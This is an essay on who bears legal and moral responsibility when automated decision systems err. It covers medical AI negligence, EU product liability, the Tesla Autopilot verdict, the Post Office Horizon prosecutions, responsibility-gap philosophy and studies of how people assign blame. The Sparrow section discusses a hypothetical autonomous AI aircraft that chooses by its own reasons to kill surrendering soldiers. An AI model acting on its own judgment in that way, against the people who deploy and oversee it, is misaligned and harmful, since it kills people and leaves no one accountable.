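Suppose a hospital's software reports a chest X-ray as normal, a radiologist glances at the image and agrees, and the patient goes home with a small lung tumour. A year later, doctors find that the tumour has spread. A regulator may fine the hospital or the software supplier for breaking its rules, but the fine doesn't go to the patient. To get compensation, the patient has to bring a claim against the radiologist, the hospital or the supplier, and each claim needs different evidence.

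### Whether the radiologist was negligent

To win a negligence claim in England, the patient must show that the radiologist owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused the harm. Doctors clearly owe their patients a duty, so the dispute is usually about the other two points.

Since *Bolam* in 1957, English courts have not held professionals negligent for acting in a way that a responsible body of their colleagues would accept. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the colleagues' view must stand up to logical analysis. This condition matters for automated results because a whole profession could get used to approving "normal" reports at a glance. A court could then find that the usual practice was negligent.

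*Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999) is a close precedent. Screeners passed three women's cervical smears as negative, and the women later developed cancer. The Court of Appeal treated what was visible on the slides as a question of fact for the judge, and accepted that a screener should pass a slide only if absolutely confident that it was normal. The health authority lost. A court could examine the stored X-ray in the same way, even if nobody knows how long the radiologist looked at it.

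Some patients can prove negligence but not causation. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless. The delay cut his chance of surviving ten years free of the disease from 42% to 25%. He received no compensation for the lost chance because even prompt treatment would probably not have cured him. Our patient therefore has to show that finding the tumour a year earlier would more likely than not have led to a better outcome.

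### Blamed for agreeing and for disagreeing

A radiologist who uses software can harm a patient by following a wrong result or by overriding a right one.

| Software's result | What the radiologist does | Harm | What the patient's lawyer can point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal", wrongly | Agrees | Missed tumour | A shadow that a careful reader would have seen |
| "Suspicious", rightly | Overrides it | Missed tumour | A recorded warning that the radiologist dismissed |
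| "Suspicious", wrongly | Agrees | Needless biopsy | An old scar that a careful reader would have recognised |
| "Normal", rightly | Overrides it | Needless biopsy | A correct result that the radiologist ignored |

To decide whether a radiologist was negligent, the court asks whether a competent radiologist could have made the same decision on the evidence available at the time. Neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the software is negligent in itself.

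A dismissed warning looks worst, and experiments with mock jurors suggest that it affects verdicts. In the earlier worked example, a detector raised 219 flags, of which 19 were correct. If a radiologist received the same numbers of correct and false flags and wrongly cleared four of the 19 correct ones, each of those four patients would have a record of the warning. The court would not hear about the 200 false alarms unless somebody produced the figures. A hospital that wants to defend its staff fairly should record every flag, including those the radiologist was right to dismiss. Otherwise the radiologist's safest course is to send all 219 patients for further tests.

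### What the employer answers for

The patient will usually sue the hospital, because an employer is liable for the negligence of its staff in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself (vicarious liability). In the English health service, the hospital pays the compensation and doesn't try to recover it from the radiologist, though the General Medical Council may still investigate the radiologist. Similarly, a factory operator is more likely to lose their job than to pay damages.

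A hospital is vicariously liable only if a member of staff was negligent. If the hospital allowed 20 seconds per X-ray and no competent radiologist could have found the tumour in that time, the patient has to claim instead that the hospital was negligent in how it organised the work. The central evidence is then about staffing, training and any warnings from the supplier that were ignored. This claim places responsibility with the people who made those choices, but it is often harder to prove than one person's mistake.

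An operator who asks a supervisor to check a result can sometimes pass legal responsibility to the supervisor. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery. The monitor therefore showed less oxygen than the baby's arterial blood contained, and staff gave him too much. The junior doctor had asked a more senior doctor to check the catheter's position on an X-ray, but neither noticed the mistake. In 1986, the Court of Appeal held that the junior doctor had met the required standard of care by asking, but that the senior doctor was negligent and the health authority was liable. The House of Lords later ordered a new trial because the excess oxygen was only one of several possible causes of the damage to the baby's sight.

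### When the software counts as defective

A negligence claim against the supplier is difficult because the patient would have to show what its engineers did wrong. Product liability removes that requirement. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), which replaces rules from 1985, requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. It expressly counts software as a product, including cloud software, and treats AI suppliers as manufacturers. A hospital can also count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a system outside the supplier's control and then puts it into service.

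A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. If its purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to prevent it. A smoke alarm that doesn't sound during a fire has failed, but nobody expects software to find every tumour. If the supplier promised to miss no more than 5% of tumours, a single miss may be one of those 5%. The patient has a much better case if the software misses 30% of tumours in the part of the lung where the patient's tumour was, and the supplier didn't disclose this.

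Instructing a radiologist to verify every result would not necessarily protect the supplier. The instructions are relevant because they help define how the product should be used. But according to the directive's recitals, which explain its articles, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a product's expected use includes foreseeable lapses of concentration. Automation bias is well documented, so a supplier would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a radiologist agreeing too readily.

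A supplier might also argue that it provided only information, as SCHUFA argued about its credit scores. The directive excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021, the CJEU held under the old rules that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed harmful advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The argument should probably fail for a scan reader, because the fault lies in how the software processed the image, not in a text that somebody wrote.

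The supplier's liability can continue after the sale. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that probably arose after the product went on the market, but it is liable if the cause was an update within its control or the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive makes suppliers pay for the damage if a missing update left the product unsafe, although it doesn't oblige them to issue updates. They are not liable if, for example, the hospital failed to install an update they had provided.

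Under Article 13, the supplier remains liable to the patient for the whole damage even if the radiologist's negligence contributed to it, although national law may let the supplier recover part of the money from the hospital. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce the compensation.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The patient still has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The supplier holds most of the evidence, so a patient who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the supplier to present the evidence in a form that people can understand, so raw logs alone may not be enough.

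Some facts allow the court to presume the rest, unless the supplier proves otherwise.

| What happened or what the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The supplier failed to disclose relevant evidence | The software was defective |
| The software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The software was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The software was defective |
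| The software was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row is the most useful for claims about machine learning. According to the recitals, patients don't have to explain how an AI system works in order to show that proof is too difficult for them. They do need evidence that a defect is likely, such as a pattern of similar misses.

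The directive's disclosure rules cover only the parties to the case and leave evidence held by others to national law. If the patient sues only the supplier, the directive doesn't require the hospital to hand over its logs. The hospital may not have the logs either, because the AI Act requires it to keep them for a minimum of only six months. A patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and can generally begin a claim up to ten years after the product went on the market. A hospital that keeps its logs for ten years can use them to show what its software reported, whether to defend itself or to help its patients.

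### Losses the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't qualify.

Many wrong go/no-go decisions therefore fall outside the directive. The Israeli dairy that flushed 2,000 litres of good milk could not have claimed, because the milk was business property. A borrower refused a loan because of a faulty score could not claim either, because the loss is money or an opportunity. Someone jailed after a false face match would need a medically recognised psychological injury. These people may have claims under other laws, but the directive would not help them prove those claims.

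Companies can make their customers bear such losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will be responsible for any money it loses. The directive wouldn't entitle them to compensation even if the agent's software was defective.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

EU countries must apply the directive through their own laws to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text set the date at 10 December, but a correction changed it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In late summer, the law firm found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve countries had drafts, seven were at an early stage, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

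Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed a new law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria had consulted on a draft, but its government hadn't sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. A patient generally can't rely on an EU directive against a private company until national law adopts it. In a country that misses the deadline, the patient may have to use the old law or seek compensation from the state for the delay.

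National laws will also differ somewhat. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland will continue to exclude that defence. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain. The directive doesn't expressly allow this change in wording, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

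Software already on the market stays under the 1985 rules, which did not make clear whether software was a product. An update that substantially modifies the software brings it under the new rules.

### The dispute over an AI liability law

The directive helps the patient sue the supplier but not the hospital. A second directive, the AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022, was meant to help with fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

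In October 2026, the parties that support the Commission's president argued in the European Parliament about whether to revive AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called their withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has also repeatedly said that the Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

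The charger is a weak example, because the new product rules will apply to software that injures someone much as they apply to a charger. Van Sparrentak's request for a law that also covers testing and development is stronger, since a supplier isn't liable under the directive for a product it never put on the market or into service. Kokalari's reply doesn't address compensation. Authorities can fine a company under the AI Act, but the Act doesn't compensate a borrower whom a bank wrongly refused, and the borrower still has to prove fault under national law without the presumptions. A narrow law that extended disclosure and presumptions to those claims would fill most of the gap.

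### A jury divides the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

Courts often find more than one party at fault. In one American case, a jury divided responsibility between the user and the maker of an automated system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and was bending down to look for it when the car crossed an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, according to Claims Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

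In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled, responsible for the rest. It decided that Autopilot's design and rollout had helped drivers become inattentive. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the amounts as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages for the two to share. Florida makes each defendant pay only its own share of the compensation, so the first two figures together are about a third of the roughly $129 million in total losses. The punitive damages are a penalty for Tesla's conduct and are added to that share.

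Tesla argued that it shouldn't be blamed for what a distracted driver did. McGee had also pressed the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. These are good reasons to give him most of the fault, but not all of it, since a maker can foresee that drivers will pay less attention when a car steers itself. Juries use no formula, and their percentages mix how much each party contributed with how badly it behaved, so the 33% doesn't mean that Tesla caused a third of the crash in the sense that the ResQu score measures.

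In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in August. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), business groups told the appeals court that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make such driving systems, but it died in committee in March, Electrek reports.

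European victims in the same position would have a stronger claim to compensation. If a court found the car defective, Tesla would owe them the full $129 million rather than a third of it, and would then have to pursue McGee for his share. The directive would also help them with evidence, because a court can presume a defect if a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant data in its possession. In the Florida case, the plaintiffs had to hire an expert to recover crash data that Tesla had said it couldn't find.

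### How contracts move the cost

The hospital and the supplier can agree in advance who will pay for a claim. An indemnity is a promise to repay the other side's losses, and a liability cap limits what one side can recover from the other. A duty to verify requires hospital staff to check the results, so the supplier can blame the hospital if they don't.

Suppose a court awards the patient €600,000 and finds the hospital 60% responsible and the supplier 40%. In many countries, including England, the patient can collect the whole amount from either one, and whichever pays then recovers the other's share. What each finally pays depends on the contract and sometimes on whom the patient sues. The table assumes that the clauses also govern claims for a share of the damages.

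| Contract between hospital and supplier | If the patient collects from the hospital | If the patient collects from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant clause | Hospital bears €360,000, supplier €240,000 | The same |
| The supplier owes the hospital at most €50,000 | Hospital bears €550,000, supplier €50,000 | Hospital bears €360,000, supplier €240,000 |
| The hospital indemnifies the supplier | Hospital bears €600,000 | Hospital bears €600,000, if it can pay |

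None of these clauses reduces the patient's €600,000. Article 15 of the directive stops a supplier from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, and British law similarly stops businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. The directive does let small software companies agree with a larger manufacturer that it won't reclaim compensation from them if their component fails, but the manufacturer still has to pay the victim in full.

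A cap also weakens the supplier's reason to fix its product, since after the first €50,000 the hospital pays for each further miss. The supplier can reply that it can't take on unlimited risk for a product that costs €30,000 a year, and that the hospital controls how people use it. A reasonable compromise is to cap ordinary claims at the amount the supplier can insure and remove the cap for defects it knew about and didn't disclose. The hospital should refuse any verification duty that its staff don't have time to perform, because signing it would create evidence against the staff.

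### Suppliers and laws that relieve the user

Some suppliers accept liability because their systems make decisions without a clinician. Digital Diagnostics, an American company, sells software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and indicates whether staff should refer the patient to a specialist. No doctor interprets the images first. The company accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance.

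This arrangement suits a narrow test whose error rates the company has measured. The software had a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 91% in the trial that led to its approval in 2018. The arrangement doesn't make the company responsible for a clinic that loses the referral letter. It also gives the company a reason to set a low threshold for referral, because the company pays for missed disease but not for unnecessary referrals.

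Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of a car that the government has authorised to drive itself is the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, that person can't be convicted of offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. A company that the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity must keep the system safe and can be fined or lose its authorisation. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer compensates victims and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

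The user still has some duties, including insuring the car and responding when the system asks them to take over. The request must give them enough time to do so, and they regain a driver's legal responsibility when that time runs out. The Act would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot only assisted him. However, it bans marketing driver assistance in a way likely to make people think the car can drive itself, and breaking that ban is an offence. The government has been aiming to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

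The Act specifies when responsibility transfers, which most go/no-go systems don't do. A hospital could do the same by deciding which X-rays the software may clear alone, with the supplier liable for those, and which a radiologist must read in full. This would make it much clearer who is answerable for each image than having a radiologist glance at them all.

### Who must prove that the data were wrong

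All these claims depend on showing that the machine was wrong. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that English criminal courts presume a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Before 1999, anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal case had to show that the machine was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and the presumption took its place. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that Parliament had also repealed the equivalent rule for civil cases, but no presumption replaced it there.

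The change was meant to avoid wasting time by calling an engineer every time the police used a breathalyser. But Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the Law Commission, which recommended the change, was wrong to reason from such simple devices. Large networked systems fail in more ways, and their users often can't see the failures.

When Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office treated it as real and prosecuted the subpostmaster who ran the branch. Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon data. Seema Misra was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more data about the system. In December 2019, a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon could have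 caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and Parliament later quashed hundreds of convictions.

According to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*, a defendant needs to raise only a little evidence against the presumption, after which the prosecution must prove that the system was reliable. But the subpostmasters couldn't get that evidence, because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the error records.

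The base rate matters here too, because few subpostmasters steal. Suppose that in a given year two in 1,000 steal and software errors create a false shortfall at one branch in 1,000. One in three shortfalls would then be false, even though the software is right about 99.9% of branches.

Operators also risk being held liable when their employer's records contradict them. In 2014, two Welsh nurses stood trial for wilful neglect because a hospital database had no record of blood glucose tests they had written in patients' notes. Trial evidence showed that an engineer from the database's supplier had deleted records. The judge excluded the data, and the nurses were acquitted. Harold Thimbleby, the computer scientist who gave evidence for them, has since proposed a new rule in *A framework to update the Common Law presumption* (2025).

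In 2025 the government asked for evidence on reforming the presumption and accepted that Horizon had shown the presumption's limits. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in policing, proposed that developers and prosecutors should have to prove that a system is reliable, including for facial recognition. Full proof in every case would be expensive, particularly for undisputed breath tests. A cheaper rule would let prosecutors rely on the presumption only after they had disclosed the software version, its known faults, its measured error rates and a list of who could alter the data. Under that rule, Misra's lawyers could have shown the jury that Horizon had faults, and the nurses' lawyers could have asked about the deleted records before the trial began.

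## Misplaced blame and the responsibility gap

Seema Misra went to prison because a court trusted faulty software over the person using it. Many people who study automation worry about the wrong person being blamed, as she was. Some philosophers worry instead that when a machine that learns causes harm, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed. They call this a responsibility gap.

### Matthias's argument from control

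Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its best-known form, which has four steps.

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for what happens when it works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.
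3. A machine that learns follows rules that nobody wrote, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control, and nobody is responsible for some of the harm it causes.

A candle illustrates the second step. If someone burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. For the third step, Matthias imagines a learning lift that has adjusted itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The maker could not have foreseen this, because the lift changed its own settings after installation.

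Another of his examples is software that looks for lung cancer in images of biopsies. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Healthy patients suffer from false alarms, but Matthias thinks the programmer did the best anyone could. He also rejects the obvious remedy of having an expert check each result, because the software is meant for places that have no expert. That objection doesn't apply to a hospital that employs radiologists and wants to save them time. But he is right that checking every result removes much of the reason for buying the software.

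The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. People can control how often a machine errs without being able to predict each error. Matthias replies that a statistic can't rule out a particular mistake, so it can't settle who is responsible. This seems wrong. A driver who speeds through a town can't predict whom they will hit, but is responsible for the danger. Likewise, a threshold owner who accepts four more missed defects in every 10,000 items doesn't know which customers will get them, but is responsible for exposing customers to that risk. The designers of the biopsy software made a similar choice when they accepted more false alarms.

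The argument is stronger when nobody could have estimated the error rate, for example because the machine keeps learning after it is tested. Regulators have mostly kept such machines out of critical go/no-go decisions, as in EASA's 2024 guidance and the draft European rules for drug factories.

### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI knows that they want to surrender and has its own reasons for killing them, so the bombing is not a malfunction. The same act by a human pilot would be a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects them all.

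The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. They also can't control what it learns later, any more than parents control their grown-up children. A commanding officer who orders an artillery attack accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if it does. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to punish the officer for its choice. The machine can't be responsible because it can't be punished. Punishment requires suffering that other people would take seriously. An army that built a machine capable of such suffering would have to worry about its death as much as a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

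Sparrow adds a premise that Matthias doesn't use, that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because an army owes its enemies at least that much respect. He therefore concludes that using such weapons is wrong. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society can't do without learning machines and must change its moral practices and laws.

Sparrow accepts that the weapons of 2007 were still more like artillery. He also accepts that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, although he expects faster combat to push armies into dropping the requirement. But he thinks a version of the problem remains even when a person decides. A fighter pilot may fire because software has marked an aircraft on the display as hostile, and if the software was wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible. The same uncertainty applies to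 anyone who acts on an automated finding they can't check.

### Which step each reply rejects

One reply is that the people who choose to deploy a machine remain responsible for what it does. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command can solve the problem because it already divides responsibility among people at different levels. This reply rejects the premise that responsibility requires control over the particular act. A commander who can't control the weapon's choice of target can still decide where to send it, for how long and with what limits.

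Sparrow could answer that nobody could have predicted this bombing. But deploying a heavily armed machine whose behaviour nobody can predict is reckless, and the commander who did so is to blame for that recklessness. The two sides then disagree less than they seem to, since both think the commander shouldn't have deployed the machine.

Someone who believes there is a responsibility gap can also point out that employers can't predict everything their staff do, yet nobody thinks this creates a gap, because an employee who does wrong can take the blame. Replacing a careless inspector with a detector may remove the carelessness, but it also removes the person who would have answered for it. This is a good reason to name someone responsible for the detector's errors before it is put into use.

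Another reply is that someone of high enough standing can accept responsibility in advance for whatever harm results. This rejects the premise that a responsible person must have controlled or caused the harm, and relies on their agreement instead. It works well for compensation. Digital Diagnostics, the maker of the eye-screening software, accepts liability for its system's diagnoses, including errors it could not have prevented individually. It works less well for blame, because volunteering to go to prison for a massacre doesn't make a general guilty of it. The agreement must also be free, so a factory operator who has to sign "I accept responsibility for all results" to keep their job hasn't really accepted responsibility.

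Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are four responsibility gaps, not one, and that machine learning is only one of several causes. The table applies their distinction to go/no-go decisions.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it is fair to blame | A well-tested detector misses a kind of crack that nobody had seen before | Compensation that doesn't depend on fault |
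| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own decisions to each other | A radiologist can't say why she agreed with the software | Recording her own reading first |
| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can get from an authority | Police can't tell a suspect why software picked out his photograph | Disclosing error rates and search records |
| Active responsibility | People who know they must prevent harm and are able and willing to do so | The supplier and the deployer each expect the other to test for cracks | A named owner for the whole safety claim |

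Matthias's argument is about the culpability gap, which is often the least troubling. Some harms are accidents, and Matthias notes that society then shares the cost, through insurance for example, instead of looking for a culprit. The active responsibility gap does more damage because it exists before anyone is hurt and makes the harm more likely. It is also the easiest to close, since that requires only clearly assigned duties and the means to carry them out.

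### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can instead end up protecting the technology's reputation, by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This can happen by accident or by design. One of her main examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447.

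On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot switched off, and so did the protection that normally prevents pilots from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but one of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled back on his control stick, which made the aircraft climb, and he kept pulling after a synthetic voice announced a stall.

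The cockpit's design then made it harder for the pilots to understand what was happening. One was pushing his stick forward while the other pulled back, and neither could feel the other's movements. The angle of the wings to the air, which should have been about 3 degrees, reached 41. The computer treated such an extreme reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The senior pilot had returned to the cockpit but couldn't work out the problem either. Less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, the aircraft hit the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

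French investigators reported in 2012 that the frozen sensors started the chain of events and that the crew's responses ultimately led to the crash. They also listed training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems among the causes. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and that replacement of the sensors had begun, though not on this aircraft.

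Elish says automation has made flying much safer, but she objects that the rules still treat the pilot as being in full control. The junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring an aircraft that flew itself, so they had little practice for the few minutes when they had to fly it. Under American certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

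### The verdict seventeen years later

In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over a 2009 crash and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the judges held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform crews properly, and Air France had not trained its pilots for it. A lower court had acquitted both in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these caused the crash. The appeal judges thought the lower court had ignored the chain of events that led to the pilots' actions, and the presiding judge said that "nothing can be held against" the pilots.

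Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would appeal to France's highest court, noting that the conviction contradicts the public prosecutor's submissions. Air France also said it would appeal, according to Newsday (2026). In *Crash du vol AF447*, the French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the ruling, having long argued that it was unacceptable to hold the crew solely responsible.

The judge was more generous to the pilots than Elish, who writes that they had enough information to react but that the system had left them poorly placed to use it. Her view seems more accurate. The pilots' actions plainly helped cause the crash, but they deserve little blame for mishandling an emergency they had never trained for.

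Operators don't always become crumple zones. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its screen indicated that no dose had been delivered, so technicians gave another. The press blamed the computer. By the time the story became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have seen it. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when the accident makes the news immediately and they had some chance, even a poor one, to prevent it.

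At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators knew something was wrong but had no direct display of a critical water level. They relied on a misleading reading and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. It later emerged that managers had known about a recurring blockage for weeks and kept the reactor running.

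An investigator can't use Elish's idea to determine how much blame an operator deserves. Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking. But police believed the safety driver had been streaming a television show. The driver deserved some of the blame, but hardly all of it. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber.

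### Whom mock jurors blame

Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* tested whether people blame operators too much. The participants were American adults eligible for jury service. In the first study, 30 of them read 16 reports of accidents in which a partly self-driving car had told its driver to take over. They rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), and the average rating was 12.5.

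The result hardly changed when other groups of 30 chose between the driver and either the AI's developers (12.5) or the company that made it (15.4). Another group of 35 gave similar answers whether the question was about fault, cause, blame or legal liability.

In some of the reports, the driver had been in control for at least half an hour, so blaming them was reasonable. But even the report most favourable to the driver averaged below 28 when the alternative was the AI. The study still can't show that people blame drivers too much, because there is no correct score to compare with.

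Avery's second study has a better comparison. He told 130 people about a judge who set bail at $40,000 for a young Black man, when $5,000 was more typical. The man couldn't pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dismissed, and researchers later suspected racial bias. Half the participants read that an AI had recommended the amount, and half that a human expert had. They rated who was to blame on a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser), and the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human. The judge had the same duty to review the recommendation in both versions, so the extra blame on the judge in the AI version came from the adviser being a machine.

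This may not be pure bias. The scale offered only the judge and the AI, so anyone who thought software can't be at fault had to blame the judge. Avery suggests people assign less fault to machines because they think machines lack moral capacity. His participants did rate the AI much lower on moral capacity, but judging by the reported p-value, these ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in assigned fault, so there must be other reasons.

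He also tested a remedy on 80 people. Half of them first read about research showing that handovers put the person taking over at a disadvantage. This group blamed the judge and the AI about equally, averaging 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the others. An expert witness might have a similar effect in court, though probably a smaller one, because the participants read an explicit statement that handovers set people up to fail and heard no opposing argument.

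In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 652 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another 682 to judge one who had missed a cancer. Within each group, the descriptions of the case differed only in what they said about AI. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

| What participants read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
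|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist clearly looked worse to participants when the AI had found the problem the radiologist missed. An AI that had also missed it did little to protect the radiologist unless participants learned how rarely the AI missed such problems. Telling participants the error rates made a large difference for the brain bleed, but the differences for the cancer were smaller and could be due to chance.

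This supports the earlier advice that hospitals should record false alarms as well as correct ones. But people can also misread the figures. If half of the AI's flags are right, a flagged scan has a 50% chance of showing a bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. Participants apparently took the figure as an excuse for ignoring the flag.

### When people blame the machine

Other experiments have found that machines can get more of the blame. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about fatal accidents involving cars with two drivers, one in charge and one able to intervene. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When both a human and a machine made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the human. Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers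 in similar situations, however difficult those situations were.

These results are compatible with Avery's. People blame a machine that acted alone or made the only mistake, but when a person also had a chance to prevent the harm, they shift blame towards that person. Most go/no-go systems give an operator that chance. A supplier that adds a final human approval to its product may therefore reduce the blame it receives, even if the approval prevents no errors.

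In all these experiments, people judged short descriptions on their own, without lawyers or other jurors. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which heard weeks of evidence, still put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, but it assigned the other third to the company.

### Whether both worries can be true at once

Both worries can apply to the same event, because one is about whom it is fair to blame and the other is about whom people actually blame. If nobody deserves blame but an employer or the public wants a culprit, they will most likely choose the operator whose name is on the form. Sparrow similarly concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they might kill, if nobody answers for the deaths, or to the officer who has to answer for them.

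But blaming the operator is usually unfair because someone else had more control, not because there is a responsibility gap. The managers at Three Mile Island had more control than the operators, as did the Post Office officials who prosecuted Misra. An investigator who finds that an operator could not have prevented the harm should therefore check who chose the threshold, the display and the staffing before concluding that nobody is to blame.

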